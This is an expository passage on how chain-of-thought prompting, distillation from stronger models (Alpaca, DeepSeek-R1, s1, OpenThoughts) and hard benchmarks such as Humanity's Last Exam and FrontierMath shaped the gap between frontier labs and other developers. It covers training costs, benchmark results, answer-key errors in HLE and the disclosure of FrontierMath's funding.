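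These users had an effective trick, but they had no reliable recipe and hadn't measured how much it helped. In the forum example, the human also supplied much of the plan. Google's researchers added a fixed format, a comparison across model sizes and tasks, and controls that ruled out simpler explanations. Most of this didn't require owning a large model. OpenAI's API offered GPT-3 in four sizes, enough to show that only the largest gained on GSM8K, and the highest score in the paper came from Codex, not PaLM. An outside group with money for the queries could have written much the same paper a year earlier.

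But the outsiders did need access to a large model that someone else had trained. When Wei and colleagues first posted their results in January 2022, no open model was large enough, and OPT-175B was still four months away. The technique depended on a very large training run, but the people who discovered it only needed access to the trained model.

### Could a small developer have seen it coming?

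A group limited to its own small models would have had a harder time discovering that chain-of-thought prompting works. How much harder depends on who is right in a dispute about "emergent" abilities. In their survey, Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it from the trend among the smaller ones. They include chain-of-thought prompting as an example. On this view, a small developer who tried the technique would have seen no improvement, or worse results, and would have had no reason to expect it to help a larger model.

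Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. A test that gives credit only for a perfect final answer can hide steady progress. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came to the correct string of digits, the sudden jump became a fairly smooth rise.

A simple model from *Inner Monologue* shows how this could happen with written steps. Suppose that a problem takes n steps, that the model gets each one right with probability p, and that any mistake ruins the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then

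P(correct) = p^n

For a problem with five steps, raising p, the chance of getting each step right, from 50% to 70% lifts the chance of a correct answer only from 3% to 17%. Raising it from 90% to 99% lifts the chance of a correct answer from 59% to 95%. A model can therefore improve steadily at single steps for a long time before its score on whole problems rises much. This calculation is only approximate because it assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one.

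Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' predictions of the correct answer improved with size even while their scores stayed near zero. But they noted that jumps also occur in multiple-choice tests, where partial credit isn't the issue, and that they could not use the smoother measure to predict where the jump would come.

Both sides imply much the same thing for a small developer in 2021. A developer who scored the individual steps might have noticed them improving and guessed that the prompt would eventually help, while one who looked at GSM8K scores would have dropped the idea. Neither could have shown that it worked without trying it on a large model, which anyone with an API account could do by then.

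The threshold could also fall. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA and GPT-3 did little better than chance while the smaller 62-billion-parameter PaLM succeeded, perhaps because its training data was better. They expected that once people knew an ability existed, further research would bring it to smaller models, as soon happened with chain-of-thought reasoning.

### From the prompt into the training data

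Worked solutions written by one model can be used to train another. Wei and colleagues had noted that paying people to write enough solutions for fine-tuning could be prohibitively expensive, and that generated data might avoid this expense.

STaR, a method published in March 2022, uses a single model both to write the reasoning and to learn from it. The model attempts problems with known answers and writes out its steps. A program keeps the solutions that reach the right answer, the developer fine-tunes the model on them, and the process repeats. Researchers at Stanford and Google developed the method using EleutherAI's GPT-J, which was far too small to gain much from chain-of-thought prompting alone.

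The other option was to train a small model on reasoning steps written by a large one. In late 2022, Lucie Charlotte Magister and colleagues fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5, an older Google model, on solutions written by PaLM. T5's GSM8K score rose from 8% to 22%, still far below PaLM's 57% but well above what prompting had achieved with models of that size.

The survey *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies* (2023) reports that small models trained to write steps lose some of their general ability on other tasks and still trail large models on questions that require a lot of knowledge. The training taught them to work in steps, but it could not teach them everything the large model had learned from its training text.

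Developers soon included worked solutions in the training of their general chatbots, which began to show their working on mathematics problems without being asked. Users had earlier got GPT-3 to do this by writing a fictional dialogue. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They learned to write long chains of steps, check them and start again when they found a mistake.

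This benefited the leading laboratories at least as much as anyone else, since they had the largest models to train and the most compute for reinforcement learning. But other developers could also teach models to reason this way with fewer resources. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, cites work from 2025 in which models learned long, self-correcting reasoning from relatively modest datasets, through fine-tuning that changes only a small share of the weights. Scrambling the order of the steps in the training examples was much more harmful than putting errors into individual steps. The models seem to have learned the structure of a good solution more than the facts in it.

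### What the prompt still adds

Chain-of-thought prompts became less necessary as models began to reason step by step without them, and they had always helped more on some tasks than others. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* summarises a meta-analysis by Zayne Sprague and colleagues, who drew on more than 100 papers and ran their own tests on 20 datasets. They found that chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly with mathematics and formal logic. On MMLU, asking for a direct answer gave almost the same accuracy unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

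In June 2025 Lennart Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School published the second of their *Prompting Science Reports*, which measured how much asking newer models to think step by step improved their answers. They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and put each question to each model 25 times under each prompt, because a model's answer can change from one attempt to the next. Models without built-in reasoning improved modestly on average, but some made mistakes on questions they had got right every time without the request. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini gained roughly 3 percentage points and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about as much, and all three took longer to answer.

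A change of 3 points in either direction is much smaller than PaLM's gain of 39, though the comparison with 2022 isn't exact because GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice and depends more on specialist knowledge than GSM8K does. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites the Wharton result as a sign that short, direct prompts may suit reasoning models better, since these models write out their reasoning whatever the prompt. A later Wharton report found that offering the model a tip or threatening it, which is also popular advice, had no significant effect on overall benchmark scores.

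A chain-of-thought prompt may even interfere with the way a specialised model learned to work, if the prompt imposes its own format. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) gives the example of Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, which produced a complete and correct solution when given only the problem. Developers still commonly use chain-of-thought prompts to evaluate new models, so some published scores may partly reflect how much a prompt designed for earlier models interferes with a newer one.

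## Training data written by stronger models, from Alpaca to open reasoning datasets

Magister and colleagues used distillation to train T5, the student, on worked solutions from PaLM, the teacher. In the 2015 version that gave the technique its name, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible answer. Outsiders train on the teacher's text instead, because an API usually returns little more than text.

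### How distillation from outputs works

The developer starts with a small set of seed questions and has a model write many more like them. The teacher answers each one. A program then throws out bad or repetitive examples, and the developer fine-tunes the student on what remains.

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) automated this for general instructions in *Self-Instruct*. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with an instruction and a sample answer. A program repeatedly gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt of eight instructions, six written by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 continued the list. GPT-3 then wrote an answer to each new instruction, along with any input text the task needed.

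Before adding an instruction to the collection, the program compared it with those already there. It used ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common, and rejected anything that scored 0.7 or more. It also removed instructions that mentioned things such as pictures, which a text model can't process. Here is how such a filter would treat four invented examples:

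| New instruction | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a name for a bakery by the sea | The Salty Bun | Kept |
| Suggest a name for a bakery by the lake | The Loaf Boat | Dropped, too similar to the first |
| Describe what is happening in this picture | Two children are flying a kite | Dropped, mentions a picture |
| Name the capital of Australia | Sydney | Kept, although the answer is wrong |

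The filter did not check facts. One of the researchers reviewed 200 of the examples and found that only 58% had an acceptable answer and 54% were valid in every part.

The last step is fine-tuning. For each example, the training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −ln P(answer | instruction)

where P is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's answer. The loss is 4.6 if that probability is 1%, and 0.7 if it is 50%. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is true, so the student learns the teacher's mistakes as readily as its correct answers.

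In this first experiment, GPT-3 generated its own training data, which contained about 52,000 instructions. Before fine-tuning, it usually responded to an instruction with irrelevant or repetitive text. Afterwards, its average score on 119 unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100, close to the 40.8 of a version that OpenAI had trained on answers written by people. GPT-3 learned to answer a request instead of rambling on from it, even though the examples were often wrong. It could hardly have learned new facts from its own output.

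### Alpaca, for less than $600

In March 2023, Stanford's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used the method to pass abilities from one company's model to another's. The teacher was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a descendant of GPT-3, and the student was the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, which Meta had released to researchers a few weeks earlier. The Stanford group started from the same 175 seed tasks and collected 52,000 examples for less than $500 in API fees. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100.

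Five students from the group compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and its teacher won 89. The result surprised the group, who acknowledged that the test was small. Alpaca seemed to invent facts more often than its teacher. For example, it gave Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced in 1974.

The $600 covers only the last and cheapest part of the work. Meta had used about 82,000 GPU-hours to train LLaMA 7B, compared with 24 for Alpaca's fine-tuning, and OpenAI had paid to build the teacher model. Alpaca was cheap because Meta shared LLaMA's weights and OpenAI sold access to its model's outputs. But LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, and OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, so Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research.

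The group later took down its public demo because of hosting costs and weaknesses in its content filters, but the data and training method were already public. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported on Alpaca-LoRA, a spin-off that a Stanford graduate had published within weeks. It could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer about the size of a credit card.

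### The criticism that imitators copied style

Other groups made similar models that spring, including Vicuna, whose developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such copies were as good as they looked.

The researchers, all at Berkeley, built two datasets of ChatGPT's answers. The broad one combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where users posted their chats, with about 37,000 examples from other public sources. They collected this data without using OpenAI's API. The narrow one held 6,000 short factual questions and answers, which ChatGPT wrote in the style of the Natural Questions test. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

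About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, again without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4, acting as a judge, showed the same trends. The benchmarks gave a very different picture. More of the broad data brought little or no improvement on MMLU, on a programming test or on Natural Questions, and sometimes lowered the scores. These are the Natural Questions results, on which ChatGPT scored 31:

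| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions | 22 | 27 |

What the imitators had learned from the conversations was ChatGPT's manner. Where ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the imitator with the most training data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself matched the first in this respect 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily mistake a confident wrong answer for a good one. (Some of the copied manner was useful. The imitators wrote less toxic text because they had picked up ChatGPT's habit of declining certain requests.)

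Gudibande and colleagues blame the falling scores on a mismatch between chatty training data and tests that want short answers. More broadly, they argue that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from its original training, and that a little fine-tuning mostly helps it use that knowledge. Training a model to repeat a stronger model's answers may just teach it to guess when those answers contain facts missing from its original training. They conclude that open developers would gain more from better base models (models before any fine-tuning) than from more imitation data.

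"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" also found that imitation could work on a narrow task, where it closed more than half of a 13-billion-parameter model's gap to ChatGPT on Natural Questions. The paper predicted that a developer whose base model was as good as the teacher's would have little trouble copying the teacher's behaviour, and it noted that its experiments covered only simple ways of choosing examples. Within two years, developers were using distillation to train reasoning models from much stronger base models, on narrower subjects and with more carefully chosen data.

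### What o1 kept hidden

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of the reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming problems and would have placed among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the mathematics olympiad. OpenAI attributed these results to reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, but did not publish the algorithm, the data or the amount of compute.

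Users could not read the chain of thought either. ChatGPT showed only a summary, and API customers paid for reasoning tokens they never saw, which the software developer Simon Willison found frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI said it wanted to be able to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning, and listed competitive advantage among its other considerations.

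Because o1's reasoning was hidden, its outputs were poor training data for other models. The answer to a contest problem may be a single number, and a model trained only on that number learns very little about how to reach it. Developers who wanted a similar model had to work out how to produce the reasoning themselves, though they knew it could be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes several laboratories following within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had both released previews of reasoning models by the end of November 2024.

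### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, along with a paper on how to train it, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The training began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

They first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. The model writes 16 solutions to a question. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code if it is a programming problem, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. A second reward encourages the model to mark off its reasoning from its answer. Nobody grades the reasoning itself. Each solution then gets a score, called its advantage, relative to the other solutions in the group:

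A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for solution i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, and we ignore the reward for format, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If the model gets all 16 right or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions that the model can solve some of the time.

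DeepSeek calls this group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The full formula has two further terms, one that limits how far a single update can push the model's probabilities and one that penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model. The usual alternative, PPO, also trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict rewards. GRPO doesn't need this second model because it uses the group average as its baseline.

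Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an exam for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. No one had given it examples of this behaviour in this phase. Guo and colleagues think the base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from because its original training data included a great deal of mathematics and code. When they tried the same approach early in the project on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, it brought no meaningful improvement on AIME.

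R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. To make R1, DeepSeek returned to the base model and trained it in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, after human annotators and another DeepSeek model had rewritten them in a more natural style.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
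3. It had the resulting model write several solutions to each of a large set of problems, and kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole collection.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

The third stage is much like STaR. Unlike the filter in Self-Instruct, DeepSeek's checked whether the answer was right.

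DeepSeek put the cost of all this at $294,000, or 147,000 GPU-hours, in a longer version of the paper that came out later in 2025. The figure leaves out the base model, which accounts for most of the compute. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total. It puts o1 at about 4 × 10^25, ten times as much, but calls this a speculative guess. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute after the original training.

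Few-shot prompting, which had helped GPT-3 so much, consistently lowered R1's scores, and DeepSeek advises against it.

### R1 as a teacher

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from the third stage to fine-tune six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama series, without any reinforcement learning. The table gives the results for four of the Qwen models. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems that are mostly easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond is the multiple-choice science test that the Wharton group used, on which guessing scores 25%.

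| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024 version) | 79.2 | 96.4 | 75.7 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The largest of these student models has about a twentieth of R1's parameters and scores within 10 points of it on all three tests. The smallest can run on a laptop and beats GPT-4o at competition mathematics, but it does only a little better than guessing on science questions.

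DeepSeek also checked whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher. It put Qwen2.5-32B through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and the model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond. The student of the same size scored 72.6% and 62.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on a large model's solutions. For a developer limited to a 32-billion-parameter model, copying those solutions took far less compute and gave better results than repeating the process that produced them. Guo and colleagues expect that going beyond the best existing models will still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

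### From 800,000 examples to 1,000

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and its student models, but not the 800,000 training examples, so outside groups collected their own. Several tried to find out how much data a student model needs.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, many of them at Stanford, published *s1* less than two weeks after R1 came out. They gathered about 59,000 questions and got solutions from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which showed its reasoning to users at the time. They dropped questions that either of two Qwen models could solve and picked 1,000 of the rest across many subjects. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on those examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, above the 44.6% that OpenAI had reported for o1-preview.

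At inference time, a program added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning and let it continue, which raised the score further, to 56.7%. The exam has only 30 problems, so this gain amounts to two more correct answers.

The choice of examples mattered more than the number. The model scored 36.7% on AIME after training on a random 1,000 examples from the same collection, and 53.3% after training on all 59,000, which was one more problem than it solved with the selected 1,000. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size did much better with 800 times as many examples, so more data still helped, but most of the improvement came from the first 1,000.

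In 2025, Etash Guha and colleagues at OpenThoughts, a collaboration across universities and companies, ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments, changing one step of the data preparation at a time. They used the results to build an open dataset of 1.2 million examples. Several of their findings were unexpected. Answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B made better training data than answers from R1, although R1 scored higher on benchmarks. Collecting up to 16 different answers to the same question was a good way to get more data. Throwing out answers that failed a correctness check, as DeepSeek had done, made little difference.

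OpenThoughts reports that its 7-billion-parameter model scored 53% on the 2025 AIME and 54% on GPQA Diamond. In its own tests, the model beat DeepSeek's student of the same size by about 15 points on AIME and 20 on GPQA Diamond. However, DeepSeek reported 49.1% for its student on GPQA Diamond, which would reduce that lead to about 5 points. OpenThoughts clearly produced a strong public recipe, but the two students started from different Qwen models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its data.

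Other open collections grew just as large. Nvidia's OpenMathReasoning, also from 2025, contains 3.2 million long solutions to mathematics problems, written by R1 and QwQ-32B. A university group can now download such a dataset and start fine-tuning without paying to query a stronger model.

### How much of the 2023 criticism still holds

The reasoning results make it hard to argue that student models learn only their teacher's style, because a program checks the numerical answers on AIME and a confident tone can't raise the score. Still, the students succeeded under conditions in which Gudibande and colleagues had thought imitation could work. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, compared with one trillion for LLaMA 13B. R1's examples came to about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as the largest set in the Berkeley experiments. The data also concentrated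 on mathematics and code, like the narrow dataset that had worked in 2023, and it spelled out the reasoning steps.

*s1* even supports part of the earlier explanation. A thousand solutions cannot contain much mathematics, so Qwen2.5 must have already learned most of what it needed, and the examples trained it to apply that knowledge in long, careful attempts. The same examples would probably have helped a weaker base model much less.

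The criticism holds best for factual knowledge. R1 and o1 were level in mathematics, but on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short questions about obscure facts, R1 scored 30.1% and o1 scored 47.0%. The contrast between mathematics and factual recall is sharper in OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 63.6% on AIME and 7.0% on SimpleQA. Epoch AI, which treats OpenAI's mini models as distilled versions of the larger ones, notes that they often do worse on tasks that depend on recall.

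A student can also look better than it is if its training data resembles the tests. When Epoch AI compared R1's students with ordinary models, distillation raised GPQA Diamond scores as much as a several-fold increase in original training compute would have, and MATH scores as much as an increase by a factor of hundreds or more. Epoch AI finds the gap suspicious, so it doesn't read either number as a gain in general ability. From a wider range of tests, it guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but it doubts that this would make up for a tenfold shortage.

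The 2025 AIME took place after R1's release, and R1 solved 75% of the problems, only slightly less than on the 2024 exam. This is evidence that the teacher had not simply memorised the answers. It is weaker evidence about the students, which were less capable outside the subjects they trained on.

Very small students remain limited. Among the models distilled from R1, the one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 27 points lower on AIME than the one with 7 billion, while the one with 14 billion scored only 3 points lower than the one with 32 billion. Yuetai Li and colleagues found in 2025 that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer often learned more from short solutions, or from weaker teachers, than from the long reasoning of the strongest models. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

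Distillation may not be enough for tasks that take many actions. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, argues that models typically need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own to reason well in a range of environments. If he is right, a lab following the leaders would have to build those environments and pay for the trial and error, even with a good teacher model.

### What was copied and what was rebuilt

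Many of these models' developers have disclosed whose model produced their training data. Alpaca was trained on the outputs of OpenAI's model, *s1* on those of Google's, and OpenThoughts' student models on those of Alibaba's. DeepSeek's licence explicitly allows people to train other models on R1's outputs, but Google replaced Gemini's visible reasoning with summaries in May 2025, which removed access to the kind of data *s1* had used.

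DeepSeek seems to have rebuilt the reinforcement learning behind R1 itself rather than copying it from o1's outputs. It had published its GRPO algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 was released. The text used to train R1's base model ended in July 2024, so it could not have included o1's answers, and OpenAI never showed o1's full reasoning. DeepSeek could still learn from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought was worth a large investment.

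Guo and colleagues added an experiment to address the suspicion that reinforcement learning only brings out reasoning a model has already copied. They used Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any reasoning model existed. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on the 2025 exam, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-following version. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve the reasoning of a model that was never trained on o1's output. This makes DeepSeek's account of R1 more plausible, though it can't show what R1 was trained on.

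DeepSeek says it trained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately generated text. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. Any developer who collects web pages after 2022 faces the same problem. Nobody outside DeepSeek can measure how much those answers helped, because the company has not released the training data. Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek of training on Claude's outputs, but that claim does not show how much R1 learned from OpenAI's models.

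The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released the weights, training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models in November 2025. The reasoning data includes part of the OpenThoughts collection, so outsiders can trace a solution from QwQ-32B through an open dataset into a new model. According to Epoch AI, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of the process, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper limit on how much distillation reduced the training needed.

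## Exams built to defeat the best models: Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

A benchmark can distinguish two models only by the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong, and these become rare as models improve. If two models score 96% and 98% on a 100-question exam, the difference may come from just two questions, and a mistake in the answer key can change it. By late 2024 the best models scored over 90% on MMLU, so researchers began writing exams that those models would fail. They used the models to choose questions and grade answers, and later to look for errors in the key.

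The non-profit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, released *Humanity's Last Exam*, one of the best-known of these exams, in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, and about 14% of them include an image (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, who had led the work on MMLU, was one of the paper's senior authors.

### How the organisers chose the questions

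Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions contributed to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. Each question had to have one definite answer that a quick web search would not find. One sample question was how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone whose question they accepted could become a co-author of the paper.

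Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam first had to try their questions on the strongest models available. Every question went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with a free-form answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the organisers allowed one model to be right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

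Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored these questions and suggested improvements. In a second round, organisers and reviewers approved the final selection. They published most of it and kept a private set, which they can use to check whether a model does suspiciously well on the public questions.

The organisers kept revising the exam after its release. They invited the public to report errors and looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search engine. They removed such a question if a person confirmed that the answer was easy to find.

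Building HLE required access to several companies' models but not ownership of any. A university group could have screened questions the same way, though it would have struggled to match the $500,000 in prizes.

### What screening does to the scores

An invented example shows how screening lowers a model's score. Suppose contributors write 100 questions. A model always gets 40 right, always gets 40 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 20, so it would score about 50%. Screening removes the 40 it always gets right and about 10 of the uncertain ones. On the remaining 50, the model gets about 5 right, or 10%, although its ability has not changed.

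A second model of equal ability would still score about 50% on the same questions if its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the second model's advantage would be smaller, but screening against particular models can tilt an exam against them.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". They kept questions that a model got right on a later attempt, and they warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The table gives their results on the text-only questions.

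| Model | Used for screening | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6 |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5 |
| o3-mini | No | 13.4 |

The size of the tilt is hard to judge from these results. The three highest-scoring models not used in screening are all reasoning models, which should do better anyway, and Grok 2, also not used, scored below three of the models that were. The comparison between o1 and R1 is more suggestive. The two were about level in mathematics and o1 was well ahead on obscure facts, yet R1 scored 0.7 points higher on HLE, though that is only about 15 questions.

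Screening probably affected another of the paper's findings. Each model had to state how confident it was in its answer, and every model's calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was above 70%. Phan and colleagues read this as a sign that models invent answers instead of recognising what they don't know. But a model can also look overconfident because the exam consists of questions it has already got wrong. A model that is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence is well calibrated, but it would be wrong every time on a test made up of only the other 20%. R1 had no part in screening and still had an error of 73%, so screening is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

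### Wrong answers in the key

Screening also tends to keep questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. Screening would keep nearly all of the 50 faulty questions and the 190 sound ones the models failed, raising the share of faulty questions from 5% to about 21%.

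Human reviewers can catch these errors, but HLE's organisers did not expect them to check a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that develops AI for science, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions. It combined human review with AI analysis and found that about 29% of the answers conflicted with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

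The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers. The figure rose to 25% when one expert's disagreement was enough to count against a question, a method Phan and colleagues consider close to FutureHouse's. They argue that one reviewer can easily miss something, such as a decades-old paper that settles the question, and that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, so a literature search won't confirm the answers.

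Humanity's Last Exam estimates that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in its whole public set. Disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, but it makes very high scores harder to interpret, because a model that scores well above 85% is probably giving some answers that experts would reject.

The organisers promised a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, and in September 2026 they released HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions.

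### Models as graders

A free-form answer on HLE can be written correctly in more than one way. If the answer key has 3/8 and a model answers 0.375, a program that compares the text will mark it wrong. The organisers therefore used OpenAI's o3-mini to grade the final results. They gave it the question, the response and the official answer, and instructed it to check only whether the answers matched, without trying to solve the problem.

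GPT-4o also graded the models' answers when contributors submitted their questions. According to the reviewer instructions, this automatic check sometimes rejected a correct answer, so some questions probably got through because the grader was wrong. Reviewers had to look for these questions and discard them.

Grading is harder when there is no official answer. In June 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, from the group behind Vicuna, introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended requests, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 marks each answer out of 10 or chooses the better of two. Its choices agreed with people's over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. However, it tended to favour longer answers, and its choice sometimes depended on which answer came first.

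Developers who couldn't afford human raters could now test a chatbot for the price of some API calls, but the scores reflected GPT-4's preferences. GPT-4 had overrated imitation models much as the crowd workers did in the experiments by Gudibande and colleagues. A developer that trains a model on GPT-4's answers and also grades it with GPT-4 particularly risks rewarding the copied style.

### FrontierMath and its sponsor

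Epoch AI kept almost all the FrontierMath problems secret and used a program rather than a model to grade answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, expert mathematicians wrote the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours, while the hardest take days. A model can run Python code while it works and use up to a million tokens on each problem. It submits its answer as a short Python function, and the grading program compares what the function returns with the known solution.

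FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in mid-2025, originally had 50 research-level problems.

OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024, a month after Epoch AI announced FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored just over 25% on the benchmark, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions.

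Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published after complaints in January 2025, describes its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the solutions, except for those to 50 problems still in preparation, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

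Under the agreement, Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding publicly. It asked before the benchmark's launch in November and received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. It then named OpenAI as a sponsor but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Epoch AI was allowed to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, but it did not do so systematically, and many did not know. Epoch AI has acknowledged this and promised to tell future contributors in advance.

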